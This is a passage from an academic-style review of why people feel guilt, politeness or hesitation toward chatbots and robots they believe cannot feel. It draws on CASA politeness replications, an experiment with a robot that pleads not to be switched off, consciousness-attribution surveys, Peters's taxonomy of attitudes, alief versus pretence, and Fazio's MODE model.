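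In their own experiment, 56 undergraduates ranked 12 items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, then exchanged views with a computer. The program based its rankings on each student's own so that it disagreed equally with everyone. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" made no difference. But students who were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like part of a team, judged the computer's information to be better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Self-interest could explain why they listened to the computer, since their evaluation depended on it. The friendliness rating is harder to explain this way, though it came from a single question. None of these results shows that students treated the computer as if it had feelings, because someone can think of a computer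 as a teammate without supposing that it feels anything.

Nass and Moon classify politeness to computers as "overlearned" behaviour, practised so often that people do it without thinking. They argue that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour can explain the findings. If they are right, the politeness result supports habit, the main rival explanation for Maya's "sorry", and gives no reason to think that the students represented the computer as having feelings to hurt. It is a less promising explanation that the students were thinking of the programmer. The same programmer presumably wrote the software on both machines, so a student who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings had as much reason to be kind on the second computer as on the first.

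### Retesting politeness

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-only experiment with 132 participants, mostly young women, at a Dutch university. She followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. The average score was 5.7 on both computers, and people's answers were no more uniform on the one that had taught them. The original difference, calculated from the reported statistics, was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. With a sample the size of Heyselaar's, the new result makes a true difference of more than about 0.4 unlikely.

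Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mostly for email and word processing, so one that taught them and praised itself was new to them. This contradicts Reeves and Nass, who held that everyone responds socially to machines because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially. On their view, thirty years of experience with computers should make no difference. But the original result may also have been largely chance, since groups of ten can easily produce big differences. If novelty made people polite, they may be polite to chatbots now and stop in a few years, whereas if the original result was a fluke, they may not be very polite to chatbots even now.

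She also mentions that the effect could have been present but hidden. People now tend to assume that computers share data, so her participants may have been polite on both machines. Their scores were close to the 5.6 that the polite group gave in the original study, although comparing scores across three decades and two countries is risky. The paper questionnaire would have been useful here, because participants would not expect the computer to have access to answers they wrote on paper.

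Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried the same idea with robots. Their 107 participants, students at a German military university, talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a human-shaped robot that asked them questions and joked with them. They then rated Pepper aloud in answer to questions from Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet. On a five-point scale of likeability, Pepper averaged 3.05 when it asked the questions, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was significant. The novelty explanation doesn't easily explain this result, because only five of the students had taken part in a robot experiment before. But the study could have missed a modest effect, and after such a short and pleasant chat, people may have had little criticism to soften.

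Nobody seems to have rerun the politeness experiment with a chatbot based on a language model. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of ChatGPT's voice mode, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) instead tested what people expect a chatbot to understand. The 327 participants, German-speaking students, followed several scenarios. In one, Hannah asks a chatbot about lunch, takes its advice and finds the cafeteria locked. She tells it, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants tended to expect the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm and reply accordingly, although it had no way of knowing that the cafeteria was locked. People make the same mistake about human listeners, so this is some evidence that they carry habits of conversation over to chatbots, though it doesn't show that they think sarcasm could hurt a chatbot.

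To apply the politeness design to Maya's case, a researcher could first ask people whether chatbots can feel, then have them work with one that keeps making mistakes. Some would rate it in the chat window and others on a separate form. The researcher would have to assure them that a bad rating wouldn't affect the help they got later. If people who firmly denied that chatbots can feel still gave kinder ratings in the chat window, those ratings might be an example of discordance.

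### One voice with two labels

If people responded socially to anything that talked, they would respond the same way whether they thought a voice belonged to a person or a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 psychology students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Everyone heard the same ten recorded questions, filtered so that the voice could pass for a human or a machine. Half the students thought they were talking to a person in another room, and the other half thought they were talking to an AI program. A hidden camera filmed them.

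The students smiled during about 13% of the questions from the supposed human and 8% of those from the supposed computer. They kept talking to fill a silence after 47% of the human's questions and 28% of the computer's. Their ratings of the interviewer's likeability and competence did not differ significantly, but with so few students the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenge the claim that people treat computers and humans alike. According to Aharoni and Fridlund, people in that experiment showed more interpersonal behaviour in a typed exchange when they thought their partner was human.

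Both studies suggest that what people think they are talking to affects even small, mostly unplanned acts. The label had an effect in the interviews even though many students suspected that the "human" wasn't one. On a scale from 0 to 1, their belief in the label averaged 0.35 for the human interviewer and 0.90 for the computer.

These findings count against the idea that belief has no effect on social responses, but belief may weaken those responses without eliminating them. Maya, for example, could feel less guilty towards her chatbot than she would towards a colleague because she thinks it feels nothing, and still feel some guilt. The students did sometimes smile at the computer. That may have been a social response, or they may have been smiling at their own answers, as people do when they fill in a form alone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had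 no group who answered printed questions.

### Switching off a robot that objects

An experiment on switching off a robot offers a closer parallel to Maya's hesitation at the delete button. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with the humanoid robot NAO, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted, joked and told stories about itself with some participants, and stuck to the task with others. An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of the participants, the robot cried out that it was scared and begged them not to switch it off.

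Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, but only one of the 42 whose robot stayed quiet did. The rest of those who heard the plea tried to switch the robot off, but they waited ten seconds on average before pressing the button, compared with just under five seconds for people who heard no plea.

The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they simply had the choice, two wondered whether the robot would carry on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good person doesn't want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to experience fear. He may have thought the robot was afraid, in which case his decision agreed with his belief, or he may have been as sure as Maya that it felt nothing.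 Horstmann and colleagues collected ratings of how alive the robot seemed but analysed only the ratings of how likeable it was, so the results don't show how many people spared a robot they thought had no feelings.

How long people hesitated is a poor measure of sympathy. They took about 14 seconds when a businesslike robot suddenly begged for mercy, but only 6 when a chatty one did, which was barely longer than when the chatty robot didn't beg. If they had hesitated out of sympathy, they should have hesitated longest over the chatty robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's outburst conflicted with people's impression of a machine that only did its job. Surprise would explain the longer hesitation well. Times in the businesslike condition also varied greatly, so a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

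Deference to the experimenter probably worked against the main result. When participants rated whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, their answers averaged near the middle of the scale, so some of those who switched the robot off may have thought they were supposed to. But participants also had ordinary reasons to leave it on. The experimenter had just told them that the data still had to be saved, so the robot's protest might have made some of them worry about ruining the study. Others could have assumed that the programmers had made the robot object for a purpose. These explanations don't fit the eight people who said they felt sorry for the robot, though people don't always know why they did something.

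Maya's chatbot never asked her not to delete the conversation, so her case is closer to that of the 42 people whose robot did not ask to be left on, 41 of whom switched it off without much delay. But she has been attached to the chatbot for several months, and deleting a conversation is permanent, whereas a robot can be switched on again. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people hesitated about three times as long to switch off a robot if it had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during a game. That hesitation too could be sympathy, or just reluctance to turn off something that had been working well.

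### Watching a robot suffer

Bartneck and other colleagues also repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Participants gave the robot what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks whenever it made a mistake, and an experimenter urged them on if they wanted to stop. According to Horstmann and colleagues, every participant gave the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a person. Yet they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

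This combination resembles Maya's state. People did to a robot what most would refuse to do to a person, presumably because they thought it mattered less, and felt bad about it anyway. But anyone might feel uneasy when a scientist insists they continue with something so strange, particularly if they have heard of Milgram and wonder what the experiment is really about. A useful comparison would have people wreck an expensive machine that shows no sign of pain. In another study that Horstmann and colleagues describe, participants were told to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and all of them did. Most giggled or laughed as they hit it, perhaps to release tension or because they were amused.

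The review *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction* (2021) warns that common methodological problems in this research may keep laboratory results from applying to everyday settings. One problem it considers is that participants pick up on what the researchers seem to want. A person who thinks a study is about compassion for robots may therefore act compassionately toward them.

Bodily responses are harder to produce on request. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed people a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy-like robot dinosaur. Horstmann and colleagues report that viewers became more physiologically aroused and expressed concern for the robot. In a brain-imaging study, people showed similar activity in the limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion, whether they watched someone mistreat Pleo or a person.

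Nobody asked these viewers to hurt anything, so obedience can't explain their arousal. But they could have been caught up in the video of Pleo as people are in a sad story, without believing that the robot suffers. They might also have been disturbed by the person in the video, since it is unpleasant to watch anyone enjoy strangling something that squeals. The similar activity in emotional regions of the brain means that both videos upset people, but viewers may have had different thoughts about the two victims. It would help to compare viewers who denied that Pleo could suffer with viewers who weren't sure.

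### Eye contact with a remote-controlled robot

*Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot* (Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues, 2023) measured bodily responses and opinions about a robot's mind in the same people. The 68 volunteers met the robot, NAO, in one of two ways. Some saw it stand up, introduce itself and follow them with its gaze. The others saw it fixed to a metal stand with its charging cable showing, and turned its head themselves with a keyboard. Everyone then looked at the robot through a window that switched between opaque and transparent. Each time the window cleared, the robot was facing either toward them or to one side.

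The introductions changed what people thought of the robot. Afterwards, participants rated statements about its mind from −4 (strongly disagree) to 4. Those who had operated it by keyboard tended to disagree that it was aware of itself and its surroundings, averaging about −1.5 per statement if the printed scores are totals. The others averaged just above zero. But the introductions made no difference to how people's faces responded. When the robot faced them, the cheek muscle used in smiling tensed more and the frowning muscle relaxed more in both groups. Both groups also had a stronger early brain response to faces, which peaks within about a fifth of a second.

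Linnunsalo and colleagues also found no significant correlations between these responses and the mind ratings, so people who rated the robot's mind lower didn't reliably smile at it less. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a social response can persist in people who doubt that a robot has a mind. It falls well short of Maya's case, though. A score of −1.5 is mild disagreement rather than firm denial, and a robot could be "aware of its surroundings" in the sense that a burglar alarm is. A slight smile also needn't involve any thought about feelings. Linnunsalo and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to smile automatically, out of habit, at a face that turns towards them. The early brain response has an even simpler explanation, because the robot turned its whole head, and a face is easier to recognise from the front.

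Later brain activity did depend on how the robot was introduced. About a third of a second after the window cleared, a response associated with paying attention to something important was stronger when the robot faced people, but only among those who had met the seemingly independent robot. This pattern fits a dual-process account, because only the later response depended on what people knew about the robot. But the other measures fit less well. The robot's gaze had no effect on skin conductance in either group, although the same laboratory had found one in earlier studies. Changes in heart rate lasted longer when the robot faced people, but only in the keyboard group, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

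### Helping a robot

Behaving kindly towards a machine might change people's opinions about its mind, but all of these experiments treat those opinions as fixed, or at least as coming before behaviour. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan to read a short story about HK-12, a relative's household robot that has broken down. In the four versions of the story, the reader repairs the robot, moves it to the next room, watches the relative repair it, or watches the relative move it.

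People who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated it as more capable of pleasure, and were more reluctant to throw it away, than people who imagined moving it. When the relative did the repairs, helping made no difference. The effect was weaker and not statistically significant on a broader set of questions about experience.

Tanibe and colleagues explain this by proposing that people think of a moral act as needing both someone who acts and someone who benefits or suffers. A person who believes she has done a good deed therefore supposes that the robot can enjoy it. Their explanation builds on work by Adrian Ward and colleagues, whose participants attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when they read about someone harming it. If the same thing happened to Maya, insulting the chatbot could make it seem more capable of being hurt, and apologising could add to that impression by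 treating the chatbot as someone who was owed an apology. Over time, her responses might weaken her denial.

The story's wording may have produced some of the effect. In the repair version, readers learned that they had "worried about" HK-12 and fixed it, while the version in which they moved it included nothing similar about worry. Asking people to imagine worrying about a robot already invites them to imagine that it has a welfare. The study also compared ratings from different people, all taken after the story, so it can't show that anyone initially denied that HK-12 could feel pleasure or that imagining the repair changed their mind.

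## What people say in surveys and interviews, and when they are pretending

Unlike most of the experimenters, survey researchers ask people directly whether they think AI is conscious or can feel, but their results seem to conflict. Depending on the survey, either about a quarter of the public or most of it denies that ChatGPT is conscious.

### Who counts as denying it

In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100. 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on the same kind of scale. Yet *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* starts from the claim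 that most people think current systems such as ChatGPT lack consciousness. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a representative US survey in which only 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences.

Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers divide up the scale. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated the question with 410 US residents. A score of 1 meant that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences", and 100 meant that it clearly does. Forty-three percent of participants chose 1, and the researchers describe the other 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness. But the median score was 6, so about half chose 6 or lower.

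The average score was 21.5, so at least 59% of the participants must have chosen a number in the lower half of the scale. If more than 41% had chosen 51 or higher, the average would have been above 21.5 even if everyone else had chosen 1. The true share in the lower half is probably much higher than 59%, because even the people who chose a number above 1 averaged only about 37. The same answers can therefore be reported as showing that most Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious or that most doubt it.

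The meaning of a low score is unclear. Someone who picks 4 might think that ChatGPT is slightly conscious, or might be nearly certain that it isn't but dislike claiming complete certainty about anything. Live Science describes the scale as a measure of confidence. The University of Waterloo's *AI conscious?* describes the 2023 result as two-thirds of people thinking that AI has "some degree of consciousness", and quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". That is a strong conclusion to draw when the two-thirds includes everyone who chose 2.

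Ladak and colleagues also asked about ordinary objects, which helps in interpreting very low scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, their participants gave a dinner plate an average of 3.6 for its capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Few of them can have thought that plates have feelings, so some people evidently choose a small number when they mean "none". A researcher who counts every score above the minimum as belief will therefore count some deniers as believers. If Maya chose 3, she would be miscounted in this way, and her guilt would appear to match her opinion.

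The number of people counted as denying that a machine is conscious can depend heavily on the cut-off. In *Do You Mind?*, Scott, Niess and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people a short video of Amazon's Alexa, the language model GPT-3 or a robot vacuum cleaner, and asked them to rate the machine's consciousness from 0 to 10. They counted both 0 and 1 as denial, since participants had to move the slider for an answer to register. By that rule, 37 people denied that the machine was conscious. The study published each participant's score, and the count would be 27 if only 0 counted as denial, or 54 if every score below the midpoint did.

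The participants' written answers make their ratings look even less reliable. P55 gave GPT-3 a 4 but wrote that machine consciousness was "not possible as it doesn't have feelings". P89 gave Alexa a 7, yet was one of four people who saw no risk in machines appearing conscious because they thought it was impossible. Some of this is probably carelessness, since the participants were doing small paid tasks online and Scott and colleagues had already rejected another 33 responses as incomplete or automated. Still, a researcher looking for people like Maya would do better to ask for a written answer as well as a rating.

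Between the two American surveys, the share choosing 1 rose from 33% to 43% in 13 months. Participants in the later survey also did a quiz in which they received advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. This doesn't seem to explain the rise, because those who did the quiz before rating ChatGPT gave it slightly higher scores than those who rated it first. People may have become more sceptical as they got used to chatbots, or the two samples may have differed.

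### Pain, awareness and having a mind

Maya feels guilty, as if she had hurt the chatbot, so questions about pain are closer to her case than questions about consciousness. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans how capable different entities are of feeling pain and pleasure. Each participant rated 13 of 26 entities, which ranged from a rock to an adult human and included 14 AI systems. ChatGPT's average score did not differ significantly from the rock's. A robot puppy scored highest among the AI systems, at 17 out of 100, compared with 97 for the human.

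Colombatto and colleagues found something similar when they asked about specific mental states. On average, respondents rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but only 12 for ten related to experience, such as guilt, fear and pleasure. So the surveys agree more than their headline results suggest. Many people won't rule out that ChatGPT is conscious in some sense, but few seem to think it has much capacity to suffer.

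Ladak's participants also rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. They rated ChatGPT higher than the rock and a computer hard drive. This resembles Maya's combination of states, since people thought ChatGPT felt about as much as a rock but deserved more concern. But harming ChatGPT could mean taking away a service that millions of people use, and a person can object to that without thinking ChatGPT would mind. The extra concern may also have come from the participants who thought ChatGPT had some capacity for feeling, which the averages would not show. Across the AI systems, ratings of experience and moral concern did tend to rise together.

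People's answers also depend on whether they are asked if an AI is "conscious" or "aware". idw's *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, describes experiments by Louis Longin and his colleagues with 1,092 people. Some read short scenarios about an AI that responded more or less strongly to its surroundings, such as noises or other people's emotions, and others read the same scenarios about a human. Ratings of awareness rose with responsiveness in much the same way for the AI and the human. But people rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human.

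*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies with 719 people in the UK, and shows that also asking about consciousness can change how people rate awareness. When people rated awareness alone, their ratings rose with how sensitive the human or machine was to its surroundings. When they rated both, they rated highly sensitive machines as less aware than equally sensitive humans. Perhaps they took "aware" to mean roughly "able to detect things" when it appeared alone, and something closer to "conscious" when it appeared alongside that word.

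A user can therefore say that her chatbot is aware of her bad mood but not conscious without contradicting herself. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of Longin's study, suggests that people may use mental terms for AI only because they have no better words. If so, two remarks that sound inconsistent may express a single opinion, and a person's choice of words isn't enough to show that she is in conflict with herself.

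People also disagree about what makes something conscious. When Scott and colleagues asked participants to complete sentences about consciousness, 56 mentioned awareness and 14 mentioned emotions, while others wrote about logic or making decisions. One pattern they found was a "tension between thinking and feeling", by which they mean disagreement over which ability is the mark of consciousness, not a conflict like Maya's between her opinion and her feelings. Someone who thinks reasoning makes something conscious might call ChatGPT conscious and add that nothing could hurt it. If she then felt guilty about insulting it, her feelings would conflict with her opinion as Maya's do, even though the survey would label her a "believer".

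Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot called Ray. They distinguish mind perception from mind ascription, which is explicitly deciding that something has a mind. They measured perception using participants' ratings of Ray on 20 capacities from 1 to 7, and ascription using their yes-or-no answers to whether Ray had a mind.

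About half said yes. (The paper's table gives 70% for the first study, but its regression results imply about 30%, so the two columns are probably swapped.) But in all six studies, the average rating for Ray's capacity to feel emotions was below the middle of the scale. Ratings of feeling still predicted the yes-or-no answer better than ratings of perceiving, acting or moral judgement. Each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise an even chance of saying yes to 64%.

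In the largest study, with 410 people, a statistical model that used only the ratings predicted the yes-or-no answer incorrectly for more than a quarter of participants. Evidently, some people who denied that Ray had a mind gave its capacities similar ratings to those given by people who said it had one. This is a gap between two things that the same person says, and it needn't involve any automatic response. A participant could think that Ray notices things and even has simple feelings, but that only a living creature, or one with a soul, has a mind.

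### Why separate surveys can't find people like Maya

Suppose one survey finds that 60% of chatbot users deny that chatbots are conscious, and another finds that 70% say thank you to them. If both surveys represent the same population, between 30% and 60% of users do both. Even if all of the 40% who don't deny that chatbots are conscious say thank you, the other 30% who say it must be deniers. The upper limit is 60% because that is the total share of deniers.

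If 30% do both, the low end of this range, then half of the deniers and all of the others say thank you, which would suggest that denying consciousness makes people less polite. If 60% do both, the high end, then all of the deniers but only a quarter of the others say thank you, which would suggest that it makes people more polite. We can't tell from the two surveys which is right.

Real survey figures also give only a wide range for how many people both deny that AI is conscious and are polite to it. If we combine the 43% who chose the lowest score in 2024 with the 67% of Americans who were polite to AI in the survey that TechRadar cited, between 10% and 43% of people do both. If we count everyone who chose a number in the lower half of the scale as a denier, which is 59%, the range becomes 26% to 59%.

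Even in the invented example, the 30% who must do both needn't be like Maya, since people can thank a chatbot out of habit. To count people like her, a researcher would have to report how many people both said a chatbot can't be hurt and had felt guilty towards one. None of the surveys described here includes that figure.

### "I know it isn't real"

One advantage of interviews and forum posts is that the same person can describe both her opinion and her feelings, as Zhang and Xie's tearful interviewee P20 and the Reddit user who loved a companion did. These accounts show that some people notice they are in something like Maya's position. They are weak evidence of how common this is, because researchers who study companion chatbots look for people who are attached to one.

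The denial in these accounts is often hard to interpret. People also say "I know it isn't real" about a film that made them cry, meaning that they can still tell the story from real life. And a person who expects an interviewer to find her relationship odd has a reason to say it first, to show that she is sensible. An interviewer could learn more by asking a narrower question, such as whether the companion would suffer if the user stopped writing to it.

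People who are close to a chatbot may also be less likely to deny that it is conscious. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Peters describes a study of the companion app Replika in which Guingrich and Graziano found that people who rated the bots as more conscious also viewed them more positively. In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people rated an imagined advanced future AI as more conscious if they also imagined forming an emotional connection with it. So the users most likely to feel guilty towards a chatbot may be among the least likely to share Maya's firm denial.

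A user's opinion may also change with what she is doing. Koban and Banks mention research on older adults with smart speakers, who tended to think of the device as a companion during a meaningful conversation and as a tool when using it for a task. Similarly, a user of a companion app might think at midnight that someone is there, and sincerely tell an interviewer the next afternoon that no one is. Her feelings might match her opinion each time. Maya, however, would say that no one is there even while she feels guilty. An interview a day later can't reveal this difference, but a question in the app during the conversation could.

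### Peters's ten attitudes

Peters lists ten attitudes that someone might have when she says that a chatbot is conscious. He orders them roughly by commitment, which he divides into practical and epistemic. She is practically committed to the claim if she is disposed to make it to other people, whatever she thinks of it. She is epistemically committed if she treats it as true in her own reasoning and decisions. The last column of the table shows which attitudes a person could have while thinking that the chatbot is not conscious, and is not part of Peters's list.

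| Attitude | What the person is doing | Could she think the opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Making the claim for gain, ready to take it back | Yes |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems expected | Yes |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group | Yes |
| Imaginative affirmation | Treating the claim as true in imagination | Yes |
| Acceptance | Using the claim as a premise without judging it true | Yes |
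| In-between belief | Sincerely making the claim, with some responses that don't fit it | In part |
| Unbiased belief | Believing it, and open to changing her mind | No |
| Biased belief | Believing it, and explaining away evidence against it | No |
| Non-bizarre delusion | Clinging to a possible but implausible belief that harms her life | No |
| Bizarre delusion | Clinging to it as part of fantastical convictions, such as that the AI is a god | No |

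Peters wrote the list for people who call chatbots conscious, and Maya denies that they are. But he also includes indirect attributions, in which a person implies that a chatbot is conscious without saying so, for instance by writing that it cares. Apologising for hurting a chatbot also implies that it is conscious. So a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious could have any of the first five attitudes on the list when she apologises to one, and none of the five is a hidden attitude. Strategic pretence and allegiance are unlikely when she is alone with the chatbot. Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company behind Replika, which advertises a companion that "cares" but says elsewhere on its website that Replika is not a sentient being. His example of allegiance is a user who calls a chatbot conscious to show support for a fan forum. The remaining possibilities are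 imagination, acceptance and conformity, along with habit, which isn't on Peters's list.

### Four explanations without a hidden attitude

Fiction probably explains much of what users of companion apps do. Peters mentions research on people who coped with grief by talking to a chatbot that simulated a partner or friend they knew was dead. Someone who tells such a chatbot about her day, and apologizes for not writing sooner, is acting as she would in a play, though she can cry real tears. Many companion apps have an invented character with a name and a personality, so a user can go along with the fiction without really deciding to pretend.

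This explanation works less well for a tool someone uses at work. Maya hadn't given her chatbot a character or a past. If someone asked what it had been doing before she opened it that evening, she would find the question silly, whereas a companion user might have an answer.

Precautionary acceptance, which means treating a chatbot as conscious just in case, only makes sense for someone who is uncertain whether it is. The surveys suggest there are plenty of such people. Many of those who gave ChatGPT a score between 2 and 20 may think there is a small chance it is conscious. Typing "sorry" takes a second, so even a 5% chance of having hurt someone is reason enough to apologize. These people would resemble Maya in almost every way, except that their apology would follow from their opinion about whether the chatbot is conscious.

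A person can also talk as if a chatbot had a mind because it helps her predict what it will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of predicting ChatGPT's replies by thinking of it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. A programmer who says that the chatbot "wants" to please her may mean no more than that. Talking this way to make predictions gives her no reason to feel guilty. Being careful in case the chatbot can feel does give her a reason, but it best explains guilt about taking a risk or breaking her own rule. Accepting that a chatbot has a mind, without believing it, is also a policy, so she should apply it fairly evenly. If she apologises to a chatbot that replies meekly but not to one that replies coldly, she probably isn't acting on a policy.

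Conformity can distort both what people say about AI and how they behave towards it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models than the others did. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, had the same result. The companion video may have changed what people believed, but they may also have inferred from it what kind of answer the researchers would find reasonable.

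People may also deny perceiving a mind in a machine in order to fit in. Koban and Banks suggest that participants in early computer studies may have been reluctant to report it because they realised that being sociable with a very simple machine had broken a norm. If so, some denials in surveys are less sincere than they look, and the feelings of the people who gave them match their private opinion. Koban and Banks also see the funerals with full military honours that soldiers gave helper robots as a sign that people readily assign minds to robots. But a soldier might attend such a funeral because the rest of the unit does, or because it honours what they went through together.

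A reasonable way to test for conformity is to check whether people behave the same way in private. A person who apologises to a chatbot only when a colleague can see her screen is probably doing it for the colleague. Maya was alone, although she may have known that the company stored her conversations. Her guilt is also harder to explain as conformity, because people can conform much more easily in what they say and do than in what they feel.

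Habit is the simplest explanation for thanks and quick apologies, and Nass and Moon used it to explain politeness to computers. It predicts that people will type "sorry" in much the same way however the chatbot's reply sounds, and that many won't remember doing it. Habit doesn't explain Maya's guilt or hesitation.

### Telling pretence from alief

Of these explanations, make-believe is the hardest to distinguish from alief, because both allow a person to feel something that she doesn't think the facts support. Gendler's point that people can choose what they imagine but not their aliefs suggests a test. A researcher could wait until a participant felt guilty towards a chatbot, then tell her to stop any pretending and treat the chatbot purely as a program. Her guilt should fade quickly if it came from pretending, but change little if it came from an alief.

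A reader may still feel low after closing a sad novel, so guilt that lasts for a minute or two after the instruction is consistent with either explanation. How the feeling began is more informative. A person who is pretending has usually done something to start the game, such as naming the chatbot or answering in character. If people feel guilty during a dull task with an unnamed chatbot, without having done anything like this, pretence is a much less likely explanation.

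Changing the story gives another test. Suppose participants and a chatbot agree that it will play a pirate who loves being shouted at and only pretends to be wounded. They insult it, and it answers, "You're right, I'm sorry, I'll try harder." If their guilt depends on the story, they should feel none, because nobody in it has been hurt. They should still feel some if the guilt is an automatic response to a meek reply, though perhaps less, since knowing that the pirate is pretending could weaken the response.

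In both tests, the researcher would need to check what participants believed with more than a rating from 1 to 100. A participant who thought there was a 5% chance of hurting the chatbot might keep feeling guilty after the instruction to stop pretending, because she had never been pretending. Participants might also take the instruction to mean that guilt is silly, and hide theirs. Measuring how long they hesitate before deleting the conversation would help with that. Even with these measures, the tests would not distinguish alief from the involuntary imagination that Ichino proposes, because a person can't stop that on request either.

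A person may also move from pretence to alief. If Gendler is right that repetition can create new automatic responses, someone who plays at having a relationship with a chatbot every night is practising guilt, affection and apology, and after a year those feelings may come whether or not she wants to play. A researcher could look for this shift by asking both new and long-term users, who deny equally firmly that their companion feels anything, to stop pretending. If pretence can turn into alief, the new users should find it easier to stop.

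## Which state guides action

Maya's guilt could be entirely automatic and still have little influence on what she does. She winces at the chatbot's mild reply, apologises, and keeps an old conversation that she meant to delete. Other users pay for a companion, follow a chatbot's advice or sign petitions for laws to protect AI. Some of these acts, like wincing, are involuntary, while others, like signing a petition, leave time to think. Perhaps the automatic response guides the quick acts and the denial that AI is conscious guides the slow ones. Social psychologists have tested a more careful version of this idea, mainly in research on prejudice.

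### Motive and opportunity

The psychologist Russell Fazio proposed the MODE model in 1990, naming it after "motivation", "opportunity" and "determinants". *The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it, such as anchovies and disgust. If the link is strong, encountering the object activates the evaluation whether or not the person wants it to. The evaluation affects how she sees the object, and therefore how she acts. She can instead weigh the pros and cons of an act, but only if she has the motivation to make the effort and the opportunity, meaning enough time and mental energy. If she lacks either, her automatic attitude is likely to guide her.

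Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested this with descriptions of two department stores. One store was better overall but had the worse camera department. Participants imagined that they needed a camera and chose where to shop. Someone relying on a general impression would pick the better store, while someone who recalled the details would pick the other. The researchers told some participants that they would have to explain their choice publicly, and made some choose quickly. Participants were more likely to pick the store with the better cameras only when they both expected to explain themselves and had time to think.

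The MODE model helps explain Maya's pause at the delete button. The corrective model explained it poorly because she had all the time she wanted, but on the MODE model, time makes no difference if she has no reason to use it. Very little depends on whether she keeps an old conversation, so she doesn't think the decision through.

People who want to counter their automatic responses can also overcorrect. In one study that Fazio and Olson describe, White participants who had negative automatic responses to Black people but strongly wished not to be prejudiced gave less prejudiced answers on a questionnaire than participants whose automatic responses were positive. Similarly, a user who is embarrassed by her fondness for a chatbot might treat it more curtly than someone who has no fondness for it.

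People also can't monitor themselves all the time. Fazio and Olson report that when White students were randomly assigned a Black roommate, the arrangement was more likely to break down if the White student had shown automatic racial bias. Maya's small choices over months about how to address the chatbot may be similar, because she could control any one of them but won't think about them all.

The model is about evaluations, such as liking or disliking something, so it has to be extended to cover Maya's case. She could like her chatbot as she likes a favourite mug, without thinking that it can feel, but her guilt involves the thought that she has hurt it. The table assumes that such a thought can guide behaviour in the same way as an automatic evaluation.

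| Act | Opportunity to deliberate | Motive to deliberate | What should guide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wincing at a meek reply | Almost none | Makes no difference | Automatic response |
| Typing an apology | A few seconds | Weak when she is alone | Automatic response |
| Keeping an old conversation | Plenty | Weak | Automatic response |
| Paying for a companion | Plenty | Strong at first, weaker at each renewal | Stated opinion, then increasingly the automatic response |
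| Following advice | Usually some | Depends on the cost of a mistake | Opinion of its competence if a mistake is costly, general impression if not |
| Supporting legal protection for AI | Plenty | Strong if she expects to defend her position | Stated opinion |

Some of these acts are weak evidence of whether the person thinks a chatbot can feel. Someone can pay for a companion chatbot because she enjoys talking to it, even if she believes it feels nothing. A person can also follow a chatbot's tax advice for the same reason she trusts a calculator.

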